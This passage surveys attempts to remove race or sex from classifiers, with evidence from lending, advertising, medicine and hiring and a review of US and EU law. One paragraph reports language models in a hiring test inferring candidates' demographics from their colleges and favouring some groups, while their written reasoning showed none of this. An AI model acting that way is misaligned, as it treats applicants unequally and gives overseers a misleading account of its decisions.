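Parikh and colleagues object to complete removal even where it is possible. A model that uses only signs of a disease will still reveal something about sex if the disease is more common in one sex. Breast cancer is an extreme case. A representation that hid sex completely would have to give men and women the same distribution of predicted risk, and the resulting errors would fall unevenly on the sick and the healthy in each group. In their experiments, complete removal raised the equalised-odds gap from 28 to 40 points on the Adult data and from 5 to 31 on the Dutch data.

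One reply is to remove only the part of the group information that the outcome doesn't account for. The representation must then have the same distribution for sick men and sick women, and for healthy men and healthy women, but the overall distributions for men and women may differ because more women are sick. This guarantees equalised odds instead of parity, and the guarantee still holds when base rates change, as long as the sick and the healthy in each group keep the same features. It also preserved much more accuracy. The AUC was 0.86 on Adult and 0.89 on the Dutch data, with equalised-odds gaps of 8 and 3 points.

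This partial removal can still hide important information, such as how severe a disease is. If women with the disease tend to have more severe cases than men with it, the representation has to give some severe cases in women the same values as milder cases in men, so a doctor can no longer read severity from it. The method also relies on recorded outcomes to determine which differences are legitimate. If doctors have been missing the disease in women, the model will treat the resulting difference in diagnoses as real.

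*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2019) proposes another approach, called "train then mask". The developer trains a model with S, so that the other features do not absorb its effect, and then gives everyone the same value of S when the model makes decisions. The developer also adds a constant to all scores to restore as much accuracy as possible.

The method always gives people with the same other features the same score. It also always ranks people within each group in the same order as the model trained with S, provided that the other features combine into a single index and a higher index means a higher score in every group. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines, which both use a weighted sum of features, meet this condition. The table gives results for linear support vector machines.

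| Data | Attribute | Accuracy, S kept | Accuracy, S deleted | Accuracy, S masked | Gap, S kept (points) | Gap, S deleted | Gap, S masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Sex | 82.5% | 82.4% | 82.3% | 17.0 | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| German credit | Age | 75% | 73% | 74% | 26 | 23 | 19 |
| COMPAS | Race | 76.8% | 76.5% | 76.6% | 35 | 22 | 20 |

Deletion reversed the order of up to 1.6 per cent of the pairs within groups, and masking reversed none. Neural networks don't meet the condition. With them, masking reversed 6 to 26 per cent of pairs, still fewer than deletion did.

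Masking does not guarantee parity and may even widen the gap between groups. In the earlier example with performance ratings, men average two more years of experience and each year is worth two points, so a masked model puts men ahead by 4 points. If men's 8-point advantage at equal experience came from biased ratings, the blind model put them ahead by 6 points, so masking narrows the gap. But if women really performed 8 points better than men with the same experience, the blind model put men ahead by 2 points, and masking doubles that lead.

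Ghili and colleagues focus on discrimination. They imagine a college that admits three quarters of the applicants from one group and half of those from another, even though it treats applicants from the first group worse than identical applicants from the second. Enforcing parity would take places away from the first group, which already suffers discrimination, while masking would give that group more places.

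Causal methods let the developer decide feature by feature which effects of S to remove. The developer draws a diagram of how S influences the other features and how they influence the outcome, marks some of the paths from S to the outcome as acceptable, and removes only the effect along the other paths. Suppose men's extra experience is worth 4 points on average, and membership of a club, to which 50 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women belong, is worth 3 points. The club then adds 1.2 points to the average gap between men and women, for a total of 5.2. An employer who accepts experience as a fair reason for the gap, but not club membership, would remove the 1.2 points and keep the 4, whereas full decorrelation would remove all 5.2. In the simplest case, the employer can remove only the club's effect by masking club membership along with sex.

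The causal diagram matters when club membership itself affects experience. If club members hear about jobs sooner, some of men's extra experience came through the club, and masking membership in the final model leaves that part in place. To remove it, the employer has to know how much experience each man would have had without the club, which ordinary hiring records don't contain. Ghili and colleagues note that causal work by Kilbertus and co-authors and by Nabi and Shpitser concentrates on cases where all the causal relationships among the features are precisely known. Even with a perfect diagram, someone has to decide whether a shorter career is a fair reason to reject a woman who took time off to raise children.

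## Evidence from deployed systems and real records

Lenders, advertisers, hospitals and employers have removed race or sex from working systems, usually leaving the proxies in place. Researchers can use their records to measure how strongly ordinary data encode race or sex and how much a disparity changed after the removal. They can seldom determine whether the accuracy-fairness frontier moved, because that requires knowing the best available rule before and after the removal.

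### Mortgages

A more accurate model can widen a racial gap in two ways. It may fit the true relationship between income and default more closely, or it may infer race from other features and use it. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, call the first flexibility and the second triangulation, and tried to separate them using data on US mortgages. They predicted default with traditional and machine-learning models, with and without race. Triangulation can at best recover race, so if a simple model that is given race still performs much worse than a flexible one, the difference must come from flexibility.

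Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. In a simple model of the credit market, machine learning also widened the differences in interest rates between and within groups, mainly because of its flexibility.

Flexibility alone can widen the gap in predicted risk between racial groups, as an invented example shows. A third of borrowers have low incomes, a third middle and a third high, with default rates of 9, 3 and 3 per cent whatever their race. The best-fitting straight line through these rates predicts 8, 5 and 2 per cent. A fifth of borrowers are Black, and 60 per cent of them have low incomes, 20 per cent middle and 20 per cent high. The line predicts an average default rate for Black borrowers 1.5 percentage points above everyone else's. A model that fits the three rates exactly raises the difference to 2 points, although race adds no information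 about default once income is known. Removing race from that model would not change its predictions, however well or badly income predicted race.

Fuster and colleagues measured both accuracy and disparity, but for models trained only for accuracy. They did not look for the most accurate rule at each permitted level of disparity.

*Credit Scores* (2024), by contrast, finds that a machine-learning score would rate low-income, young and minority consumers more favourably. The two results are probably compatible, because the first study compares prediction methods on mortgage data, while *Credit Scores* compares a new score with the existing ones. A better score can help minority borrowers if the existing one is bad enough at assessing them.

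Neither result isolates the effect of deleting race. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) tests this effect in a simulation based on mortgage applications made in Boston in 1990. The original data show which applications succeeded but not which borrowers later defaulted, so Gillis and Spiess simulated the defaults. They trained two methods on 2,000 simulated applicants with about 50 features each and tested them on 2,000 more. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, deleting race barely changed the differences in predicted risk between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. Also deleting the ten features most correlated with race narrowed the differences but did not eliminate them.

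The simulation by Gillis and Spiess is weaker evidence of reconstruction than it appears, because they built it so that race has no direct effect on default. In the earlier linear model, this means γ is zero, so deleting race would leave the gap unchanged however well the other features encoded race. The simulation shows that a gap can persist without any use of race, but it doesn't measure the encoding or the frontier.

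Deleting race from a lending model could also widen a gap between groups. Credit agencies may treat loans from finance companies less favourably than bank loans, and minority borrowers may rely on finance companies more. A lender that knows an applicant's race can give the credit score less weight where it predicts repayment less well, but a lender that doesn't know can do this only as far as other features reveal race.

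### Race from surname and address

American mortgage lenders record applicants' race, but lenders generally may not ask for it on car loans and most other consumer credit. To check those loans, regulators estimate applicants' race, usually by a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The method starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname, then updates it using where the applicant lives. For example, 22 per cent of Americans named Smith are Black. About 6 per cent of Black Americans live in California, compared with 8 per cent of white Americans and much larger shares of Hispanic and Asian Americans, so the estimate for a Smith in California falls to 17 per cent. Real applications use the immediate neighbourhood instead of the state. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race.

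The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which supervises American lenders, tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications with recorded race. Its *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) reports an AUC of 0.95 for identifying Black applicants, compared with 0.87 from surnames alone and 0.90 from addresses alone. The table groups applicants by their estimated chance of being Black.

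| Estimated chance | Applicants | Black applicants | Share who are Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 160,733 | 1,466 | 1% |
| 10–50% | 19,988 | 3,311 | 17% |
| 50–80% | 4,504 | 2,464 | 55% |
| 80% or more | 5,210 | 4,630 | 89% |

Guessing "Black" whenever the estimate was 10 per cent or more would correctly classify 88 per cent of Black applicants and 89 per cent of the others. The total variation distance is therefore at least 0.77, which is high for two pieces of information. The encoding is strong but clearly partial. Black applicants were only 6 per cent of the sample, so about two thirds of the people labelled "Black" would not be Black, and only 39 per cent of Black applicants had an estimate of 80 per cent or more.

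The estimates also added up to 14,262 Black applicants, a fifth more than the true 11,871, probably because the method relies on census figures for the whole population, which is less white than the pool of mortgage applicants. Counting only the applicants with estimates of 80 per cent or above would have been less accurate still, undercounting the true total by more than half.

BISG does less well for small businesses. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, compared it with the self-identified race of borrowers in the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), an American pandemic loan scheme for small firms. BISG's classification of borrowers as Black or not had a correlation of only 0.52 with self-identification, while a classification from LinkedIn photographs, partly checked by hand, reached 0.87.

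They then studied about 12,000 applicants on Lendio, an online loan marketplace. Lenders approved Black applicants less often than others, by 1.3 percentage points when race was inferred using BISG and 2.3 points when it was inferred from photographs.

In Greenwald and colleagues' model, lenders cause part of this difference. A regulator who sees only estimated race will be satisfied if lenders approve more people with a high estimated chance of being Black. Lenders therefore favour these people whether or not they are Black, and the gap between Black and other applicants with the same estimate stays the same. A classifier trained for parity without access to the sensitive attribute reorders people within each group in the same way, but here the regulator is the one who lacks the attribute.

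Random misclassification could explain most of the difference. If BISG's errors were unrelated to approval, and it labelled about the right number of people as Black, a correlation of 0.52 would shrink a true gap of 2.3 points to about 1.2, very close to the reported 1.3. The comparison of gaps is therefore poor evidence that lenders were gaming the measure, although the Lendio correlation may differ from the PPP one.

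The method used to estimate race can reverse the direction of a measured gap. In *Imputing Race*, Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez (2026) compared seven methods on 267,212 PPP loans with self-reported race. BISG and two other methods reversed the gap between Hispanic and Asian borrowers in the use of fintech lenders. All six methods that assign individuals to a group undercounted Black owners, and the worst put them at 3 per cent of borrowers instead of 24.

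Some of this error comes from assigning each person to the most probable group, which also fails in the earlier examples with groups A and B. In addition, the loan records gave business postcodes, which are less informative than home addresses. BIRDiE, a method that adjusts the estimated gap without assigning anyone to a group, came within a few points of the true gaps among white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. It did worse when one of the groups was Asian. Albright and Gamboa-Arbelaez suggest this is because Asian surnames also reveal country of origin, which may itself affect borrowing.

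### Facebook's advertising audiences

In 2019 Facebook settled a housing discrimination lawsuit by changing Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people and finds other users who resemble them. For housing, credit and job adverts, Facebook introduced a version called Special Ad Audiences that ignored age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, postcode and the profile field "interested in". The original version remained available for other adverts, so the two could be compared directly.

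Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, made lists of 10,000 New York voters with different shares of men. They gave each list to both versions of the tool and ran the same advert to the resulting audiences. When the list contained only women, women made up 96.1 per cent of the people who saw the advert through the original version and 91.2 per cent through the new one. When it contained only men, the shares of men were above 99 and 95 per cent, respectively. Lists restricted to one age group also produced similar audiences in both versions.

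Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an advert, so the researchers inferred it from the number of people an advert could reach. In one case, an advert could reach 397,000 people in North Carolina. Excluding a large list of white voters lowered this to 360,000, so 37,000 of those voters were in the audience. An advert aimed only at the list could reach 81,000 people, so the audience contained about 46 per cent of them. The table gives the results from lists of a single race.

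| List given to the tool | Version | Share of Black voters included | Share of white voters included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Original | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Demographic fields removed | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Original | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Demographic fields removed | 10.4% | 35.8% |

When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with 20 voter lists for each race, they found that the racial skew was slightly smaller after deletion. In this table, the skew, measured as the difference between the last two columns, rises from 45 to 50 points for the list of Black voters and stays at 25 points for the list of white voters. Most people in these audiences did not appear in the voter records, so their race is unknown.

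A list made up only of women differs from the general population mainly in gender, so giving it to the tool is close to training a classifier to guess gender. The results show that Facebook's remaining data encode gender very strongly for some users. But each audience contained only the 1 per cent of the US population who most resembled the list, and the data could encode gender almost fully for these people and much more weakly for everyone else. If the viewers were typical of the audience, and men and women are equally common in the population, the tool selected about 1.8 per cent of women and 0.2 per cent of men. The parity gap is therefore only 1.6 percentage points, although the selection rate for men is about a tenth of the rate for women.

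To imitate a real employer, the researchers generated millions of possible email addresses for Facebook's own staff, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. They advertised jobs to the audience that the new version built from this list. Men made up 88 per cent of the people who saw the advert, compared with 54 per cent for an audience built from random phone numbers.

Facebook also decides which members of an audience see an advert, and this added a skew that removing sensitive attributes from the audience tool could not affect. In one roughly balanced audience, 72 per cent of the people shown adverts for supermarket jobs were women, and 66 per cent of those shown adverts for artificial intelligence jobs were men.

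The audit compares disparities but doesn't measure accuracy, such as how many people responded to the adverts or were suitable for the jobs, so it can't show how deletion affected advertisers' results. Facebook's owner, Meta, later abandoned this approach. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, it agreed to retire Special Ad Audiences, and it then built a system that uses BISG to estimate race and adjusts who sees housing adverts.

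### X-rays and clinical formulas

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) reported that AI could recognise patients' racial identity from medical images, even though the images contain no explicit race attribute to remove. In the version published in 2022, with Judy Gichoya as first author, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Obvious explanations such as body-mass index, which alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, did not account for these results. The best X-ray results are close to full encoding of race, while the mammogram result is clearly partial.

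In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI in Real-World Generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that diagnostic models used demographic information as a shortcut. A model's ability to learn to recognise race would not by itself have shown this. Correcting for the shortcut reduced the gaps between groups on data like the training data, but the models with the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness on that data often lost their advantage on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer in the new settings. The trade-off estimated at one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to the trade-off at another.

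Clinical formulas have far fewer inputs than image classifiers, so removing race from them can change the predictions much more. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used equation from 2009 also included age, sex and race, and raised the estimate for Black patients by 16 per cent. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared it with two versions that ignore race, using patients whose filtration rate had been measured directly. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute for a standard body size.

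| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Race included | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| Race term dropped, rest unchanged | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| Refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The second row is a form of masking after training, and the third is ordinary deletion. Creatinine, age and sex are weak predictors of race, so the refitted equation cannot reproduce the old adjustment and divides the error between the groups. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free equations more accurate and narrowed the difference in error between the groups, because it provided better information about the kidneys and so reduced the need for a proxy for race.

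Whether such an error harms a patient depends on how the estimate is used. An estimate that is too low can lead to an earlier transplant referral, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug.

Removing race has made some cancer predictions worse for minority patients. Khor and colleagues (2023) predicted colorectal cancer recurrence among 4,230 patients. Their model without race or ethnicity missed 12.0 per cent of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1 per cent among white patients. Adding race and ethnicity narrowed the difference. The estimates for each group are imprecise because relatively few patients had a recurrence.

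In a study of colorectal cancer risk among 77,836 adults, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found that recorded family history predicted cancer less well for Black participants, probably because their records were less complete. A model that excludes race has to give the absence of a recorded family history the same weight for everyone, so it underestimates the risk of some Black patients. Including race raised the Black share of the tenth of participants with the highest predicted risk from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent, which could give more Black patients access to screening. These clinical studies report accuracy and disparity for only a few chosen models, so they do not show the full range of possible trade-offs between the two.

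### Résumés without names

Parasurama and Sedoc found that a résumé's wording still partly reveals gender after the name is removed, and language models can act on such clues. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked several commercial and open models to choose candidates for interview. When the instructions included realistic details about the employer, interview rates for matched candidates differed by up to 12 per cent between demographic groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Candidates' colleges were enough for the models to infer demographics and favour some groups, and this did not show in their written reasoning. Editing the models' internal representations of race and gender reduced the differences to below 2.5 per cent.

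The best field evidence on what happens after deletion concerns human recruiters. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports an experiment in which the French public employment service randomly assigned participating firms to receive résumés with or without names. Firms that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. One explanation is that recruiters made allowances for weak points, such as a gap in employment, when they could see a minority name. The other is that the firms that volunteered were unusually well disposed towards minorities, so the result may not hold for employers in general.

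### Why the frontier stays out of view

Most of these organisations learn outcomes only for the people they select. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 540 of them repay. Nobody knows how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid, so the lender's accuracy could be anywhere from 54 to 94 per cent. A fairer rule would approve some of the rejected applicants from the disadvantaged group, and its accuracy depends on whether they would repay, which the lender's records do not show. The lender could find out by approving a random sample of the people it normally rejects, but it would lose money on many of them. The Boston mortgage data, by contrast, include rejected applicants but do not record defaults, so Gillis and Spiess had to simulate them.

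Even complete outcome data would give only one combination of accuracy and parity gap before deletion and one after. Suppose that deleting sex lowers an employer's parity gap from 20 to 15 points and its accuracy from 80 to 79 per cent. If the best classifier that uses sex and has a 15-point gap is 79.8 per cent accurate, the employer has lost 0.8 points of accuracy that it could have kept at the same gap. If that classifier is only 79 per cent accurate, deletion was as good as any other way of narrowing the gap to 15 points. The observed figures are the same in both cases. An analyst would need the individual records to tell them apart, by searching for the most accurate rule at each gap, with and without the attribute.

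Outside auditors rarely have those records, and they cannot retrain the system or choose which changes are made to it. Facebook removed eight fields at once, so the audit can't separate the effect of removing gender from that of removing relationship status, a proxy for gender.

The kidney studies come closest to providing the data needed to estimate a frontier. Researchers record each participant's race and measure filtration directly, regardless of what an equation predicts. They could therefore estimate the best rule for a decision such as transplant referral at each permitted gap between groups, then do the same without using race.

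## How anti-discrimination law treats a reconstructed attribute

Many organisations delete sex or race from a classifier because they believe the law requires it. Others use the attribute in training and withhold it only when the classifier makes decisions, often for the same reason. The legal protection either policy gives depends on whether a court looks at the classifier's inputs, its developer's intentions or its results.

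### Treatment and impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main American law on discrimination at work, covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination. It includes decisions openly based on race or sex and the deliberate use of a proxy. Lipton and colleagues give literacy tests for voters as an example of such a proxy.

A disparate impact claim does not require proof that the employer intended to discriminate. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two tests. These requirements excluded Black workers far more often than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to the job. Congress wrote this kind of claim into Title VII in 1991. A worker first shows that a practice has a disproportionate effect,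 and the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

The 1991 act also forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment-related tests. If a classifier's score counts as such a test, an American employer cannot use group-specific thresholds, although they are the most accurate way to equalise selection rates.

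European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. The law allows few exceptions to the ban on direct discrimination, and the motive is irrelevant. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

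The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes treated a proxy as the characteristic itself. In *Dekker* (1990), it held that refusing to employ a woman because she was pregnant was direct discrimination, since an employer can refuse only women for that reason. Pregnancy identifies an applicant's sex with certainty, even though most female applicants are not pregnant.

Computer scientists borrowed the American legal terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" for properties they could write as formulas. Satisfying either formula does not settle the legal question, so Lipton and colleagues prefer "treatment parity" for a classifier that does not receive the sensitive attribute and "impact parity" for equal selection rates. A literacy test has treatment parity, but officials who adopt one to stop Black citizens from voting are still discriminating intentionally. An employer that selects 50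 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women lacks impact parity, but may be acting lawfully if its criteria are job-related and no fairer alternative would work equally well.

### The case for judging the copy like the original

If applicants' titles reveal their sex, a blind classifier can make exactly the same decisions as one with a cut-off of 0.60 for men and 0.40 for women, even though only the second lists sex as an input.

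Lipton and colleagues argue that the copy should be "no less legally suspect" than the original classifier as a form of disparate treatment. A court that looked only at the inputs would give an employer who intends to discriminate an easy way around the law. Lipton and colleagues add that disparate treatment is illegal by definition, but that it is debated whether treatment disparity, a classifier's open use of the attribute, is legal. A court might therefore treat the two classifiers alike by allowing both.

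Wilms and Heitz point out that the problem can arise without bad intentions, because a method that searches for the best trade-off may imitate group-specific thresholds without the developer's knowledge. They ask whether this hidden use of thresholds is discriminatory if the open use is, and what this means for the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination. The answer could decide a European case, because a company can justify indirect discrimination much more easily than direct discrimination.

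American courts often ask whether the outcome would have been different if the person's sex had been different, as the Supreme Court did in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020). Suppose a man with a 55 per cent chance of success is denied a job because his title is "Mr". He would still be denied it if only his sex were different, but he would get it if his title were different too. The second comparison seems fairer, since he has that title because he is a man.

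The result of the comparison is different when the inputs only partly encode sex. If the classifier uses only work history, a man and a woman with unbroken careers face the same cut-off of about 0.53. Being a woman would have helped the man only if it had also changed his career, and nobody can know whether it would have.

The usual defence of blind classifiers is that they treat people with identical records identically. Under full encoding, no man and woman have identical records, so this defence never applies between the sexes. Under partial encoding, a man and a woman can have identical records, which strengthens the legal case for treating a blind classifier differently from one that uses sex. But partial encoding also leads the classifier to reorder people within each group. A woman who loses her place because she resembles a man may find little comfort in knowing that a man with her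 record would have lost his too.

### Designing a test before anyone takes it

The opposing argument relies on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave promotion exams in its fire department, then discarded the results because hardly any minority candidates would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong basis in evidence to believe it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. But the Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity.

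The legal scholar Pauline Kim, in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017), argues that *Ricci* does not stop an employer from revising a biased algorithm for future use. The firefighters had already studied for and taken the exam, so discarding the results took something away from particular people, whereas changing a model before it assesses anyone does not. Lipton and colleagues cite Kim's paper when they say that blind parity-trained classifiers apply this approach of designing the test in advance and fit well with the ruling.

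The timing of a change to the exam's scoring might matter. The written part counted for 60 per cent of the score and the oral part for 40 per cent. The Court suggested that changing these weights after seeing the results could have broken the 1991 ban on altering scores based on race. Choosing the same new weights before the exam, to give minority candidates a better chance, would look much more like designing a test. A parity requirement in training likewise changes feature weights before the classifier scores any applicants.

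A later case about school admissions gives this position some support. Fairfax County in Virginia replaced the entrance exam at a selective public school with a policy that reserved places for pupils from every middle school. Officials hoped for a more diverse intake, but assessors did not know applicants' race. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The case concerned the Constitution, not Title VII, and the Supreme Court does not endorse a ruling by declining to review it.

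Written and oral exams both measure ability to do the job, but some blind classifiers use attributes that do not, such as hair length and titles. A classifier that rewards long hair only because women tend to have it seems closer to a literacy test than to a redesigned exam, although its purpose is to include people. That purpose may not make it lawful. In the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against affirmative action in college admissions, Chief Justice Roberts repeated an old warning that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

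The design argument is therefore most convincing when the parity requirement shifts weight between features that are all relevant to the job. A developer can check this by training an aware classifier on the same features. If a feature adds nothing to the aware classifier's predictions but has a large weight in the blind classifier trained for parity, it probably serves only as a substitute for the attribute.

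Lipton and colleagues also see a practical advantage in openly setting a separate threshold for each group, because policymakers can understand the thresholds and debate whether the difference is fair. The settings that control a blind parity-trained classifier are harder to reason about, and its probabilities no longer have a clear meaning.

### Evidence of a less discriminatory alternative

In a disparate-impact case, the parties may argue about whether the company could have met its needs with a smaller disparity. Emily Black, Kim and three co-authors argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that companies should have a duty to search for such alternatives in advance, because a prediction problem almost always has many equally accurate solutions. Sometimes deleting the sensitive attribute produces such an alternative, as in Höltgen and Oliver's example with income and education.

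Wilms and Heitz propose the accuracy-fairness frontier as a benchmark for this search. Suppose the actual classifier of the employer described earlier has a gap of 25 points and is 70.9 per cent accurate. It is then slightly below the frontier, and a rule on the frontier is just as accurate with half the gap.

But that rule uses cut-offs of 0.55 for men and 0.45 for women, which the 1991 ban may forbid. Wilms and Heitz compute the frontier for classifiers that may use the attribute, so their benchmark is more useful to a defendant than to a plaintiff. If a company's classifier is on this frontier, no classifier with the same data can be fairer without losing accuracy. If the classifier is well below the frontier, the fairer rule may be available only to someone who can lawfully use sex in decisions. A plaintiff would do better to compute the frontier for blind classifiers, or to produce a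 blind classifier that beats the company's.

Two of Lipton and colleagues' experiments on public data illustrate the difference. On income records, a blind parity-trained classifier predicted high incomes for women at 29 per cent of the men's rate. Group-specific thresholds raised this to 53 per cent with the same 85 per cent accuracy, but an employer might not be allowed to use them. On records of credit card default, the parity-trained classifier was 74 per cent accurate, and the lower of the two groups' predicted default rates was 85 per cent of the higher. An ordinary blind classifier was 82 per cent accurate and had a ratio of 88 per cent, so a lender could lawfully have used a classifier that was both more accurate and closer to parity.

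Wilms and Heitz expect the aware frontier to be easier to estimate than each individual's chance of success, but small differences would still be hard to prove. With 1,000 test cases, an accuracy of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the 1.25 points lost by closing the gap in the employer example. Testing both rules on the same people reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. The frontier also does not show how much accuracy a company should have to give up, since a court must decide what counts as serving the business equally well.

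Wilms and Heitz point to a method by Sarah Cen and co-authors that lets outsiders without full records test whether a better model exists. It uses test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it was trained on.

### American rules in December 2026

Less discriminatory alternatives matter only where the law recognises disparate impact, and federal support for that doctrine has shrunk. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII. The Supreme Court recognised such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

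Lending rules have changed more. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) amends the regulation that implements that act, the main federal law against credit discrimination. The old regulation recognised an "effects test", and its official commentary warned that neutral factors in a credit-scoring system could fail it. The new regulation states that the act does not recognise the test. The agency argues that the act lacks the references to effects that the Supreme Court found in other laws. The old regulation based the test on the act's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as the lender's motives.

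Under the new rule, whether a lender violates federal credit law by using a reconstructed attribute depends largely on intent. Some supporters of the change argued that the ban on disparate treatment already covers a lender who deliberately uses a proxy to discriminate. Under the CFPB's reading, a lender whose model reconstructs race only because doing so improves its predictions would probably escape liability, even if it made the same decisions as a lender who discriminated deliberately.

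The CFPB's reasoning also creates a risk for lenders who try to reduce disparities. When it proposed the rule, the agency worried that disparate-impact liability might lead lenders to consider prohibited characteristics when developing their policies. A lender that trains a blind classifier for parity considers those characteristics during development. The new rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders could openly consider race or sex to help people who would otherwise struggle to get credit.

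The CFPB had changed its practice before the rule took effect on 21 July 2026. It told Congress in the spring that it had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington in May, arguing that the agency had no authority to eliminate disparate-impact claims that the statute allows. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and that written arguments are due to run until 12 January 2027. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and an association of community development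 organisations filed a second case in Massachusetts in October. The rule therefore applies for now, but a court could strike it down.

An article on Mondaq still advises lenders to test for disparate impact, because they remain liable for it under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws. Some states also regulate proxies directly. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's employment regulations on automated decisions, in effect since October 2025, define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. Neither rule requires the proxy to reveal the protected attribute exactly.

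### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

European data protection law restricts developers' use of many sensitive attributes, even for reducing bias. The restrictions cover "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. They may still apply when a developer infers the attribute from other data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the special categories include data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name.

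The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for bias and take steps to correct it. Article 10(5), the subject of *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024), allowed them to process special categories of personal data for this purpose under strict conditions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems and models.

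The main conditions are as follows:

- The processing must be strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, must be inadequate for the purpose.
- The developer must pseudonymise the data, control and document access to them, and keep them from other parties.
- The developer must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
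- The developer must record why it needed the data.

The EU's data protection authorities asked in January that the processing remain strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review, and the final text uses those words. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment postpones the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Under a recital (an explanatory note in the law), the permission should apply earlier, so that providers can start correcting bias before those duties begin.

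These conditions are easier to meet with a blind parity-trained classifier than with group-specific thresholds. A developer can use ethnicity in training, check the result and then delete the data. With group-specific thresholds, the developer needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the system operates, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete. The law may therefore lead developers to choose the method that loses more accuracy when the other features only partly encode ethnicity.

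The duty to correct bias also leaves the choice of method to developers. Ceccon and colleagues note that policymakers may expect developers to remove strong proxies, but a classifier trained for parity without the sensitive attribute as an input relies on those proxies to close the gap between groups. Article 4a permits the use of sensitive data, but courts must still decide under the EU's equality directives whether the finished classifier discriminates, directly or indirectly.
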